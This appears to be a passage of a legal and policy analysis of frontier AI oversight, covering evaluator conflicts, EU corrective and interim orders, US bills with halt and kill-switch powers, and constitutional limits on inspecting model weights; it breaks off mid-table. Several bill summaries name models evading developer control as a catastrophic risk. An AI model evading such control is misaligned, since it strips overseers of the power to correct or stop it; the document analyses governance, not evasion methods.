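Some critics worry more about evaluators' beliefs and relationships than about their pay. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to the companies they would police and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many people in the movement consider AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers.

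One of the cases concerned METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. A lead outside investigator is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR says it accepts no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials say the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have built frontier models are well suited to evaluating them.

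The two complaints imply opposite errors. An evaluator who fears an AI catastrophe might exaggerate a model's dangers, while one with friends at the developer might play them down. METR's November report on Anthropic publicly contradicted the company, which is some evidence against the second worry. It does little to answer the first, since someone inclined to exaggerate the danger might have reached the same conclusion.

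Personal ties are the easier problem to regulate. Uuk's proposal for European experts would require them to declare the interests of close family members and bar anyone whose close relatives had current ties to a developer. With such a rule, nobody would have to argue about an investigator's integrity afterwards. But the regulator would lose some good evaluators, perhaps quite a few in so small a field.

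Evaluators' beliefs about AI are a poor reason to exclude them. Worrying about meltdowns does not make a nuclear inspector biased, and a regulator that screened evaluators for their opinions could soon be accused of choosing the results. But a team whose members all share one view of AI may overlook the same things. Commercial evaluators could bring a different outlook. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and omit, for example, how often a model writes code with security flaws. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it has an interest in making that criticism, but other testers can check it. Having a second team with different sympathies repeat the most important tests would be a better safeguard than asking the first team what it believes.

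## What a regulator may do with the findings

Testers who find a dangerous flaw in a model may have no authority to do anything about it. Legislators can give officials the power to gather evidence about a model without the power to change what its developer may sell or run, or the reverse. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) calls audits and disclosure the "detection layer" of a law and liability its "consequence layer". Khan argues that detection binds nobody unless the law defines its consequences.

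Officials can reasonably test a model on a suspicion, but they need stronger evidence to ban it. An unnecessary test takes up a company's staff time and exposes some of its secrets, while an unnecessary ban deprives the company of a product and its customers of whatever benefits that product would have brought them.

How much better depends on the cost of two errors, stopping a safe model and releasing a dangerous one. Suppose tests leave a 10% chance that a new model would enable a cyberattack costing $10 billion. Another month of work would settle the question and fix any fault, at a cost of $200 million in lost sales and benefits. If *p* is the probability of danger, *H* the harm and *D* the cost of the delay, waiting is worthwhile when

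*pH* > *D*, or *p* > *D*/*H*.

The break-even probability here is 2%, so officials should delay the model's release. A judge who could block the release only if the danger were more likely than not would allow it. But if officials stopped models whenever the probability reached 2%, they could stop 49 safe models for each dangerous one. The figures are also guesses, which officials could adjust to justify almost any decision.

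### Evaluators who report but cannot block

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a deployment. The developer would decide whether to deploy, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

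Khan considers the deadline the main weakness of the plan, because the requirement would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI could finish 24 evaluations a year and five developers submitted a total of 30 models and major updates, at least six would go out without a completed evaluation. A developer could also use up the time by being slow to give testers access, unless the law started counting only when testers had everything they needed. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension, which would make the developer wait if the government was slow.

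There are reasonable arguments for leaving the release decision with the developer. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from controlling a company's releases is a legitimate aim. Evaluators who can't block a model may also be more willing to report weak evidence, since a mistake won't stop a launch. AISI's warning about Anthropic's Mythos mattered even though AISI had no power over the company. But Anthropic had already decided to hold that model back, and a developer racing a rival might publish an alarming finding and launch anyway.

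Under OpenAI's plan, inconclusive evidence leads to release, so the public bears the risk until testing improves, and the more likely error is releasing a dangerous model. Inconclusive results would probably be common on the most serious questions because, as Khan points out, there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself.

### Corrective orders under Article 93

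The European Union lets developers release models without permission and gives the Commission power to intervene later. Article 93 of the AI Act speaks of "requesting" measures, but a developer that ignores a request risks the same maximum fine as one that withholds documents. The standard of proof varies with the measure:

| Measure | What the Commission must establish |
|---|---|
| Comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54 | That the measure is necessary and appropriate to secure compliance |
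| Reduce a systemic risk | That an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at Union level |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | That the measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Make a developer's commitments binding | No breach; the developer must offer to reduce a systemic risk |
| Interim measure, under the implementing regulation | Urgency, a risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the Act |

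Recall is the most drastic measure, but it has one of the vaguest standards. Article 93 doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before the Commission can recall it. The general EU principle of proportionality would fill some of the gap, since a court would ask whether a less drastic measure, such as a new filter, could have solved the problem.

The standard for ordering a developer to reduce a systemic risk is more exact, and it is more demanding in that officials must first have carried out an evaluation. They also need a "serious and substantiated concern", which is less than proof that the model will cause harm, so they could probably act on the 10% chance in the example above if good tests supported it. The AI Office is not publicly known to have ordered an evaluation, so it may not yet be able to use this power in practice, however worrying the documents it has received.

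The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

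Tarn, the invented company whose filters let through 8% of attacks instead of the 2% it reported, might promise to get below 2% within 60 days and pay for a repeat test. The European Commission would get a remedy without having to prove a breach first, and Tarn would avoid a damaging decision. If the repeat test showed that 5% of attacks still got through, the Commission could act again. The Commission's implementing regulation lets it reopen closed proceedings for a fine if the developer breaks its commitments, supplied misleading information, or has a model whose systemic risks have changed significantly.

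Commitments also have drawbacks. Tarn would keep selling the model for those 60 days, so its customers and the operators of power stations would bear the risk. Other developers would learn less about what the law requires from a settlement than from a reasoned decision. Christoph warns that if early dialogues end in vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Office is reluctant to confront them.

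Another weakness of withdrawal is that the maximum fine for ignoring the order could be less than a developer would lose by leaving the European market. Most large companies would still comply, if only because their business customers would hesitate to use a product that the Commission had ordered off the market.

### Interim measures

Investigations take months, so Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These may include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight shows a breach.

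That standard suits an emergency because officials can stop the harm before they finish an investigation, but they must still identify a rule the developer has probably broken. Suppose a model turns out to be able to disable hospital networks, although its developer followed every testing procedure the law required. Officials may struggle to find a breach even if the danger is plain. The Commission would then have to rely on Article 93, or argue that failing to foresee the danger was itself a breach.

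The power is also open to legal challenge. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. The implementing regulation cites two articles of the Act that let the Commission set arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A developer could argue that a rule about procedure cannot create a power to ban a product. The Commission could reply that proceedings would be pointless if the damage happened before they began, but this is a weaker legal basis than it has for recalls, which the Act expressly allows.

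Legislators could have avoided the problem by following the Digital Services Act, which contains a similar power over online platforms in the statute itself. That Act also requires each interim order to last for a specified, renewable period, whereas Article 5(3) sets no time limit. The AI Act does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to punish the underlying breach instead.

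Unless officials impose an interim measure, a dangerous model may stay on sale while they investigate, putting the public at risk. Once they impose one, delay harms the developer, which has to persuade a judge to suspend the order or wait for a ruling. The European arrangement therefore favours release until officials have some evidence of a breach, and can then abruptly shift to favouring restriction.

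### Approval before release

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers wait for permission, under a system overseen by a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

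Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves and had failed on both social media and foreign interference online. This argument supports binding rules, but those could be corrective orders instead of prior approval. The better argument for prior approval is that some releases cannot be reversed. Criminals need only a few days with a model to plan an attack, so a recall ordered the following month would come too late.

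In Europe a developer can sell its model without hearing from the government, but under a licensing law it has to wait for approval. The delay harms the developer and everyone who would have used the model. It may also reduce safety. For example, a hospital's security team might have to wait for a model that finds software flaws while attackers use a foreign one that anybody can download.

If the evidence is inconclusive, the regulator can withhold approval, so it is more likely to block a safe model than to approve a dangerous one. Officials also have an incentive to err this way. An official who approves a model that later helps someone attack a power grid can expect to be questioned in Congress, but the people a delayed model would have helped may never know what they missed. Critics of drug regulation have complained of this imbalance for decades. AI regulators would also face strong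 pressure to approve models, from a few very rich companies and from politicians worried about China. If approval became a formality, the government would be endorsing models without testing them rigorously.

How strict a licensing law was would depend partly on what happened when the regulator missed its deadline. If the law treats a missed deadline as approval, it has the same flaw as OpenAI's blueprint, but if it treats one as refusal, an understaffed regulator can impose a ban by accident.

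Licensing also raises the question of how much a developer can change a model before it needs fresh approval. A company that updates its model every month could not wait 45 days for permission each time. The July version of the FRONTIER Act offers a possible starting point in its definition of "substantial modification", though it uses the term for disclosure rather than licensing. In the U.S. House of Representatives' text, the term means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new risk assessment necessary, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. The regulator would have 180 days to write the detailed criteria.

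### Blocking and halt orders in the House bills

The draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This comes close to prior approval, but a model could be released unless the secretary blocked it, whereas the MONITOR Act would require the regulator to approve it first. If the evidence were evenly balanced, that difference could determine whether the model was released.

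The draft would also let CAISI regulate development before any finding about a particular model. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and require specified levels of human oversight. They say this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would address dangers that arise inside a company, which a ban on sales does not prevent. They would be the hardest orders to justify with evidence, because officials would be acting on a forecast.

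The commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost as soon as the bill became law. According to the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the bill's sponsors describe this as a "targeted" authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and promise due process. Most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in March 2027, the secretary could halt models that spring, but most of the new testing system would not start until September 2028.

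In the meantime, the secretary would have a new emergency power but hardly any new power to gather evidence. Evidence would have to come from tests that developers had agreed to, incident reports under state laws, or whistleblowers. The secretary would therefore be more likely to miss a dangerous model that nobody had reported, or to halt a safe one because of a leaked document that nobody could check. The emergency power is still worth having early, since an obvious emergency needs no elaborate evaluation. Bringing forward the power to demand documents and access would make the emergency power safer to use.

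The revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, although Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The July version defines the danger as a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help with a weapon, evade control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Information that people could already find elsewhere doesn't count.

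The definition covers a company's development, storage and use of a model as well as its release, so it avoids some of the European dispute about unreleased models. But it sets no minimum probability, and the word "imminent" narrows it less than it appears to. The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, that includes any catastrophic risk from a model already in use, even if the disaster is unlikely to happen for years. A judge might insist on a reading closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent". Congress could settle this by specifying whether the risk or the harm must be imminent.

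Other proposals would give similar powers to different officials. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, because an order might otherwise be impossible to carry out. In September, Senate negotiators were also considering a power to block unsafe models, a duty of care for developers and a provision overriding state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

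### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The numbers match those in the July FRONTIER Act, but the list of causes is shorter and omits, for instance, chemical and nuclear weapons.

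Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to petition a federal court for an order, because it could not issue one itself, and make its own detailed case. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

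Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. The judge would certainly have that harm in mind, because Commerce could not win without proving a grave risk. But American courts ordinarily weigh the hardship on both sides when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, and a statute that lists only the harm from blocking the model could lead a judge to give that harm extra weight.

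Hashim says the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, largely because it would override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* concludes that Commerce would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. Commerce also could not set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress. Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on company security, and thinks it handles containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

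An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill contained the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, which it had promoted since June, and called them "sensible policies". But Khan describes that framework as a testing regime, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. The October draft keeps a power to block, but only when a catastrophe is imminent and a judge agrees, which is a much narrower condition than failing a test. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

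Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. This inference about motive is plausible after the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models. The best argument for the draft is that a judge could stop an administration from using safety as a pretext to punish a company it disliked. Opponents of the draft would have to trust the administration's officials to use a broader power honestly.

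The drawback is that delay would work against Commerce, and so against the public. If the evidence was inconclusive, Commerce would lose and the model would stay on sale, so the more likely error would be to leave a dangerous model on sale. Congress could reduce that risk and still keep the judge's role by allowing a 14-day order on preliminary evidence, which would expire unless Commerce then proved its case. In the example of the $10 billion cyberattack, a mistaken 14-day order would cost a little under $100 million.

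## Constitutional limits on compelled access

A developer ordered to give officials access to its model can ask a court to strike down the order or the statute that authorizes it. No court appears to have ruled on a government demand for access to a frontier model, so judges would have to rely on cases about other subjects, including plumbers, junkyards, pesticides and cartels. Those cases settle many questions about inspecting businesses, but it is still uncertain how courts would apply them to model weights.

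### Searches of American businesses

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In September 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to inspect the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The firm's president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. The inspector said no, and that the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant, which the inspector did not have.

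In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with a business owner who had refused entry to an inspector. It held that an inspector whom the owner turns away generally needs a warrant or its equivalent, even if a statute purports to allow entry without one. This warrant is easier to get than a criminal one because officials don't need evidence of a violation. They can instead show that they chose the business under a neutral plan, and a judge can approve the inspection without alerting the owner. An AI regulator could probably get warrants to inspect every developer above a spending threshold once a year without suspecting any of them of a violation.

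The government had also argued that an employer who lets employees into a work area has opened it to inspectors. The justices replied that an inspector "is not an employee" and, without a warrant, has no more right to enter than a member of the public. Employees remain free to report what they see, so a law protecting whistleblowers raises no Fourth Amendment problem. But employees' access would not by itself justify a law giving evaluators similar access.

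There is an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In November 1982 five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a New York statute that allowed inspections without a warrant. Burger had neither the required licence nor the required record of vehicles and parts. The officers copied down identification numbers, found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen, and arrested Burger. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the search and set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

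- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners to expect inspections for specific purposes, and limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

The U.S. Supreme Court later considered penalties for refusal in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record details of their guests and show the records to the police on demand. An owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the requirement to show the records, by five votes to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the police's demand before they faced a penalty.

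This requirement is less of a burden than it sounds. A review is required only if the owner objects, and an administrative law judge can conduct it. If officers reasonably suspect that the owner will alter the records before the review, they can guard the records until then. The equivalent for AI would be an order to preserve the weights and logs while a judge heard the developer's objection.

### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

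If frontier AI were a closely regulated industry, Congress could authorize warrantless inspections if it met the conditions in *Burger*. In *Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court counted only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. It excluded hotels because they are not intrinsically dangerous and most of the rules they follow apply to many other businesses. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little reads the decision as restricting the warrant exception. However, according to Open Casebook, several federal appeals courts have extended the exception to inspections under food and drug law.

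The best precedent for allowing AI inspections without a warrant is *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). A quarry company argued that inspectors needed a warrant because quarries had no long tradition of regulation, having come under federal rules only in 1966. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument, saying it would lead to the absurd result that new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant. An AI law could also copy features of the mining statute, which fixed the number of inspections each year and forbade inspectors to force their way in. If an owner refused entry, the government had to go to court, where the owner could ask for an order protecting trade secrets.

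*Burger* is a less certain precedent for a new industry. New York had added its inspection rule only three years before the search, but the U.S. Supreme Court also relied on at least 140 years of rules for junk shops, and frontier AI has no predecessor with a comparable history of regulation. Despite the junk shop rules, Justice Brennan objected in dissent that the majority had found pervasive regulation "in the barest of administrative schemes".

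Frontier AI would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry today. No federal statute requires developers to hold a licence or meet safety standards, and the state laws rely mainly on disclosure. Adding an inspection clause would probably not be enough, since the justices remarked in *Patel* that the city had "wisely" not claimed that its inspection rule made hotels closely regulated. A law like Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would have a better chance if it combined approval before release with detailed standards and regular inspections.

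State constitutions can restrict inspections more than the U.S. Constitution does. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court declined to follow the U.S. Supreme Court and rejected the closely regulated exception under the state constitution. If New York added inspections to its RAISE Act, the law might need a warrant procedure even if a federal inspection law would not.

Hiring private evaluators would not necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment either. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. A court might similarly treat an independent verification organisation as the government's agent if the law dictated what it must inspect.

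### Demands for documents

American agencies have much more freedom to demand documents than to enter buildings. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Labor Department had demanded newspaper publishers' records to find out whether federal wage law covered the publishers and whether they were breaking it. The publishers objected that the government had no evidence of a violation. The Supreme Court held that the government didn't need any if Congress had authorised the investigation and the documents were relevant to it.

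In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and said an agency may investigate simply because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. But the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

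An American version of Article 91 of the EU's AI Act would therefore very probably survive a constitutional challenge, as long as developers could contest a demand before any penalty applied. This would be true even if officials could question companies they did not suspect of wrongdoing. Officials would also do better to send a specific written request than to have inspectors search through files. In *Barlow's*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Labor Department's claim that its inspectors needed no warrant to examine any records directly related to an inspection.

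Since a model's weights are stored as files, a regulator might try to demand a copy of them as a document. It is unclear whether a court would allow this. The regulator would have a reasonable case if it needed one model to investigate a particular incident, but a weak one if it wanted every model the developer had trained. A judge might also find the demand unreasonable if the regulator could run the same tests on the developer's own servers without the risk of storing a copy.

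### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing health, safety and environmental data, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress later allowed the agency to publish some of the data and to use it when assessing competitors' products, and Monsanto sued.

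The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) established that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken them depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about safety data | No |
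| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality only within stated limits | No |

The majority thought that a heavily regulated company should have expected possible disclosure before 1972. Justice O'Connor of the U.S. Supreme Court was puzzled by this, because regulation was no lighter after 1972, when the majority thought the company could expect confidentiality. The decision nevertheless makes clear that legislators should state the terms of confidentiality before they collect the secrets, and keep to them.

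Monsanto could seek compensation but could not stop the agency from acting. If courts applied the same rule to AI, a developer might be unable to prevent officials from disclosing its secrets but could seek compensation from the government afterwards. Compensation for the weights of a leading model could reach billions of dollars.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that warning companies in advance is not always enough to avoid a taking. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, and the state could publish them if doing so might reduce health risks. A federal appeals court in Boston struck down the requirement as a taking. It distinguished *Monsanto* because the pesticide company had received a valuable benefit, its registration, in return for its data. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California, where most frontier developers are based, but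 those courts could find it persuasive.

Developers and regulators would therefore argue about whether permission to sell a model is a government benefit. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) gives developers some support, because the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. A regulator would compare frontier models to pesticides, since both can be dangerous, while a developer would compare them to raisins. The regulator's argument is weakest for a model that the developer uses only internally, because the developer hasn't asked for permission to sell it.

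Both cases concern disclosure to competitors or the public. A secret keeps most of its commercial value when officials examine it without disclosing it, so a court would probably see confidential testing as ordinary regulation, provided officials prevent leaks.

### Evaluators on the premises

According to AK Land Law, a California regulation required farms to admit union organisers to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this was a physical taking, which requires compensation however little the owner loses.

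A resident evaluator who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks would spend 1,920 hours a year in the office, while the organisers could spend 360 hours a year on a farm.

However, the majority made an exception for inspections. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that health and safety inspections "will generally not constitute takings" (quoted in Kelley Drye's *Supreme Court Decision in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid May Provide Businesses*). The government may require access in return for a benefit such as a permit or, as Sachs (2022) explains in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, to avoid a risk to the public. According to OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, the access must have an "essential nexus" with the regulation and be roughly proportionate. The majority rejected the organisers' access because it saw no connection to any benefit for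 the farm or risk to the public.

An evaluator who checks for dangerous capabilities has that connection, so an annual inspection would almost certainly fall within the exception. It is harder to predict whether a permanent presence would. Gibson Dunn (2021) notes that the persistence of the organisers' access strongly influenced the ruling, and that the majority distinguished it from traditional inspections. The Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog argues that the decision undermines existing inspection programmes despite the exception.

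The nuclear industry's resident inspectors are the best answer to these doubts, because they work in federally licensed plants. Howe reports in *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access* that Roberts specifically mentioned licences as a lawful basis for requiring inspections. Congress would therefore have a stronger case for placing resident inspectors in AI companies if it made their access a condition of a licence.

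It is unclear whether the ruling, which concerned people entering land, also covers an official who logs in to a developer's servers from a government office. A developer could argue that the official is occupying its computers.

### Publication, confidential reports and speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In 2022 California passed a law requiring large social media companies to send the state reports, which it would publish, on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express views on controversial subjects.

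A law that makes AI developers publish their safety frameworks could face a similar challenge. American courts are more lenient when the government requires a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells. A company's statement that it tested a model for 40 hours is close to a plain fact, but its claim that the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to an opinion.

Keeping compelled disclosures confidential reduces the First Amendment problem but does not remove it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give these assessments to the attorney general on request. The law kept the assessments confidential, but the court still held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made businesses form and express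 opinions about content.

An AI regulator would be safest demanding existing records or access to a model, since neither requires the company to express a view. Ordering a developer to write an essay on whether its model spreads harmful ideas would be more open to constitutional challenge.

Blocking a release raises a different question, because it may prevent speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine approval regulation, under which a developer needs government permission to release a model. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, because people write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect the weights, because these instruct a machine and nobody reads them for their ideas.

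The main precedent for this distinction is *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case in which the government required a researcher to get a licence before publishing encryption software. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which they say the appeals court declined to protect. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the court left open whether object code is protected and later withdrew its opinion. They acknowledge that the case is not binding and that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

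If the First Amendment does apply, Mark and Scher expect courts to treat approval regulation as an "administrative prior restraint", a licensing system that delays speech without banning it outright. It would need four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing approval;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify refusal.

Anthropic's draft bill would easily provide the last two of these, since it would make the Commerce Department prove its case to a judge. A licensing law that treated a missed deadline as a refusal would be more vulnerable, because it would not guarantee a prompt decision.

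Mark and Scher think these safeguards would be unnecessary if the rules did not depend on the content of a model's output. That is hard to achieve for some safety tests. A rule against models that give instructions for making a biological weapon depends on that content, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Supreme Court accepted preventing terrorism as such an interest in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Mark and Scher expect judges to accept the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons more readily than the more speculative danger of losing control of AI.

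Mark and Scher are more pessimistic about classifying AI research as secret. Courts allow the government to forbid publication in advance only in the very rare cases where publishing would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Both work for AI safety organisations and call approval regulation sound policy, but they advise legislators to assume that courts will give AI strong protection.

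The distinction between algorithms and weights matters more for blocking a release than for inspecting a model, because officials who read an algorithm in confidence do not prevent anyone from publishing it.

### Inspections under European law

European judges also protect businesses from arbitrary inspections, but they let the European Commission start an inspection without a court's approval. In 1987 the chemical company Hoechst refused to admit Commission officials who were investigating a suspected plastics cartel. Hoechst argued that its offices had the same protection as a home. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, but held that EU law protects companies against "arbitrary or disproportionate" intervention by public authorities. It also held that Commission officials cannot force their way in without the help of national authorities, who must follow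 their own country's safeguards.

*Roquette Frères* (2002) clarified what a national judge may check when the Commission asks for that help. The case arose from an inspection of a French company suspected of fixing prices. The judge may ask the Commission to explain its suspicion and must refuse measures that are arbitrary or excessive. However, the judge may not demand the Commission's whole file or decide whether the inspection was necessary. The Court also accepted that the right to respect for the home can sometimes protect business premises, which softened *Hoechst*.

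*Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015) is especially relevant to resident evaluators. The Court confirmed that the Commission does not need a judge's permission before an inspection if judges can fully review it afterwards. But it annulled two later inspection decisions because the Commission had told its officials about a separate suspicion before the first search, and they had found documents about it there. The same problem would arise if a resident were sent to test a model's cybersecurity with private instructions to look for copyright violations.

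Proportionality applies to remote access as well as to searches. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, any restriction on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of that right, be necessary, and genuinely serve a public interest or protect other people's rights. A developer could rely on its rights to property and to conduct a business, and argue that officials could have answered their question with less access.

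### Silence and self-incrimination

EU law gives companies a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a French chemical company challenged the European Commission's questions about a plastics cartel. The European Court of Justice held that the company had to supply facts and existing documents, even if they helped prove that it had broken the law. But the Commission could not make it give answers that amounted to admitting the infringement.

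Under Article 91 of the AI Act, officials could ask a developer for the log of every test it ran in June, but probably could not ask it to explain why it had unlawfully skipped the test for biological weapons.

Individuals have stronger protection than companies. Italy's financial regulator, Consob, fined a man identified as DB €50,000 for failing to cooperate with an insider-dealing investigation, after he repeatedly postponed a hearing and then declined to answer questions. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the EU Court of Justice held that people may stay silent if their answers could expose them to criminal penalties, or to administrative penalties of a criminal nature. This right to silence doesn't excuse refusing to attend a hearing or using delaying tactics.

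An engineer who might face such a penalty could therefore refuse to answer a resident evaluator, but the company would still have to hand over the engineer's test records. The outcome is less clear if the engineer's answer would incriminate only the company, since the narrower protection under *Orkem* would then apply.

American companies have no right against self-incrimination, although their employees do when officials question them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if the records incriminate that person. A developer could not withhold weights on this ground, because the weights already exist and are not a confession.

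### An order for continuous access to the weights

Suppose a regulator orders a large developer to give resident evaluators continuous access to its model weights. The developer faces a daily fine from the moment it refuses.

In the United States, the order would probably be an unconstitutional search. Under *Patel*, a company outside a closely regulated industry must be able to seek review before it faces a penalty, and this order imposes the fine first. Even if a court accepted that frontier AI was closely regulated, the order could still fail because it sets no limits on purpose, time or place. The property claim is harder to predict, because the inspection exception in *Cedar Point* might not cover a permanent presence. The speech claim is the weakest, because the developer can still publish whatever it likes.

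In the European Union, the immediate problem would be legal authority, because Article 92 of the AI Act gives officials no express power to station anyone on a developer's premises. If legislators added such a power, an order for continuous access to a model's weights would still have to be proportionate. Both the duration and the scope of that access could be challenged, because officials might need only a month of testing or one layer of the model's activations.

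The regulator could improve its chances under both systems by redrafting the order:

| Original order | Redrafted order | Main legal reason |
|---|---|---|
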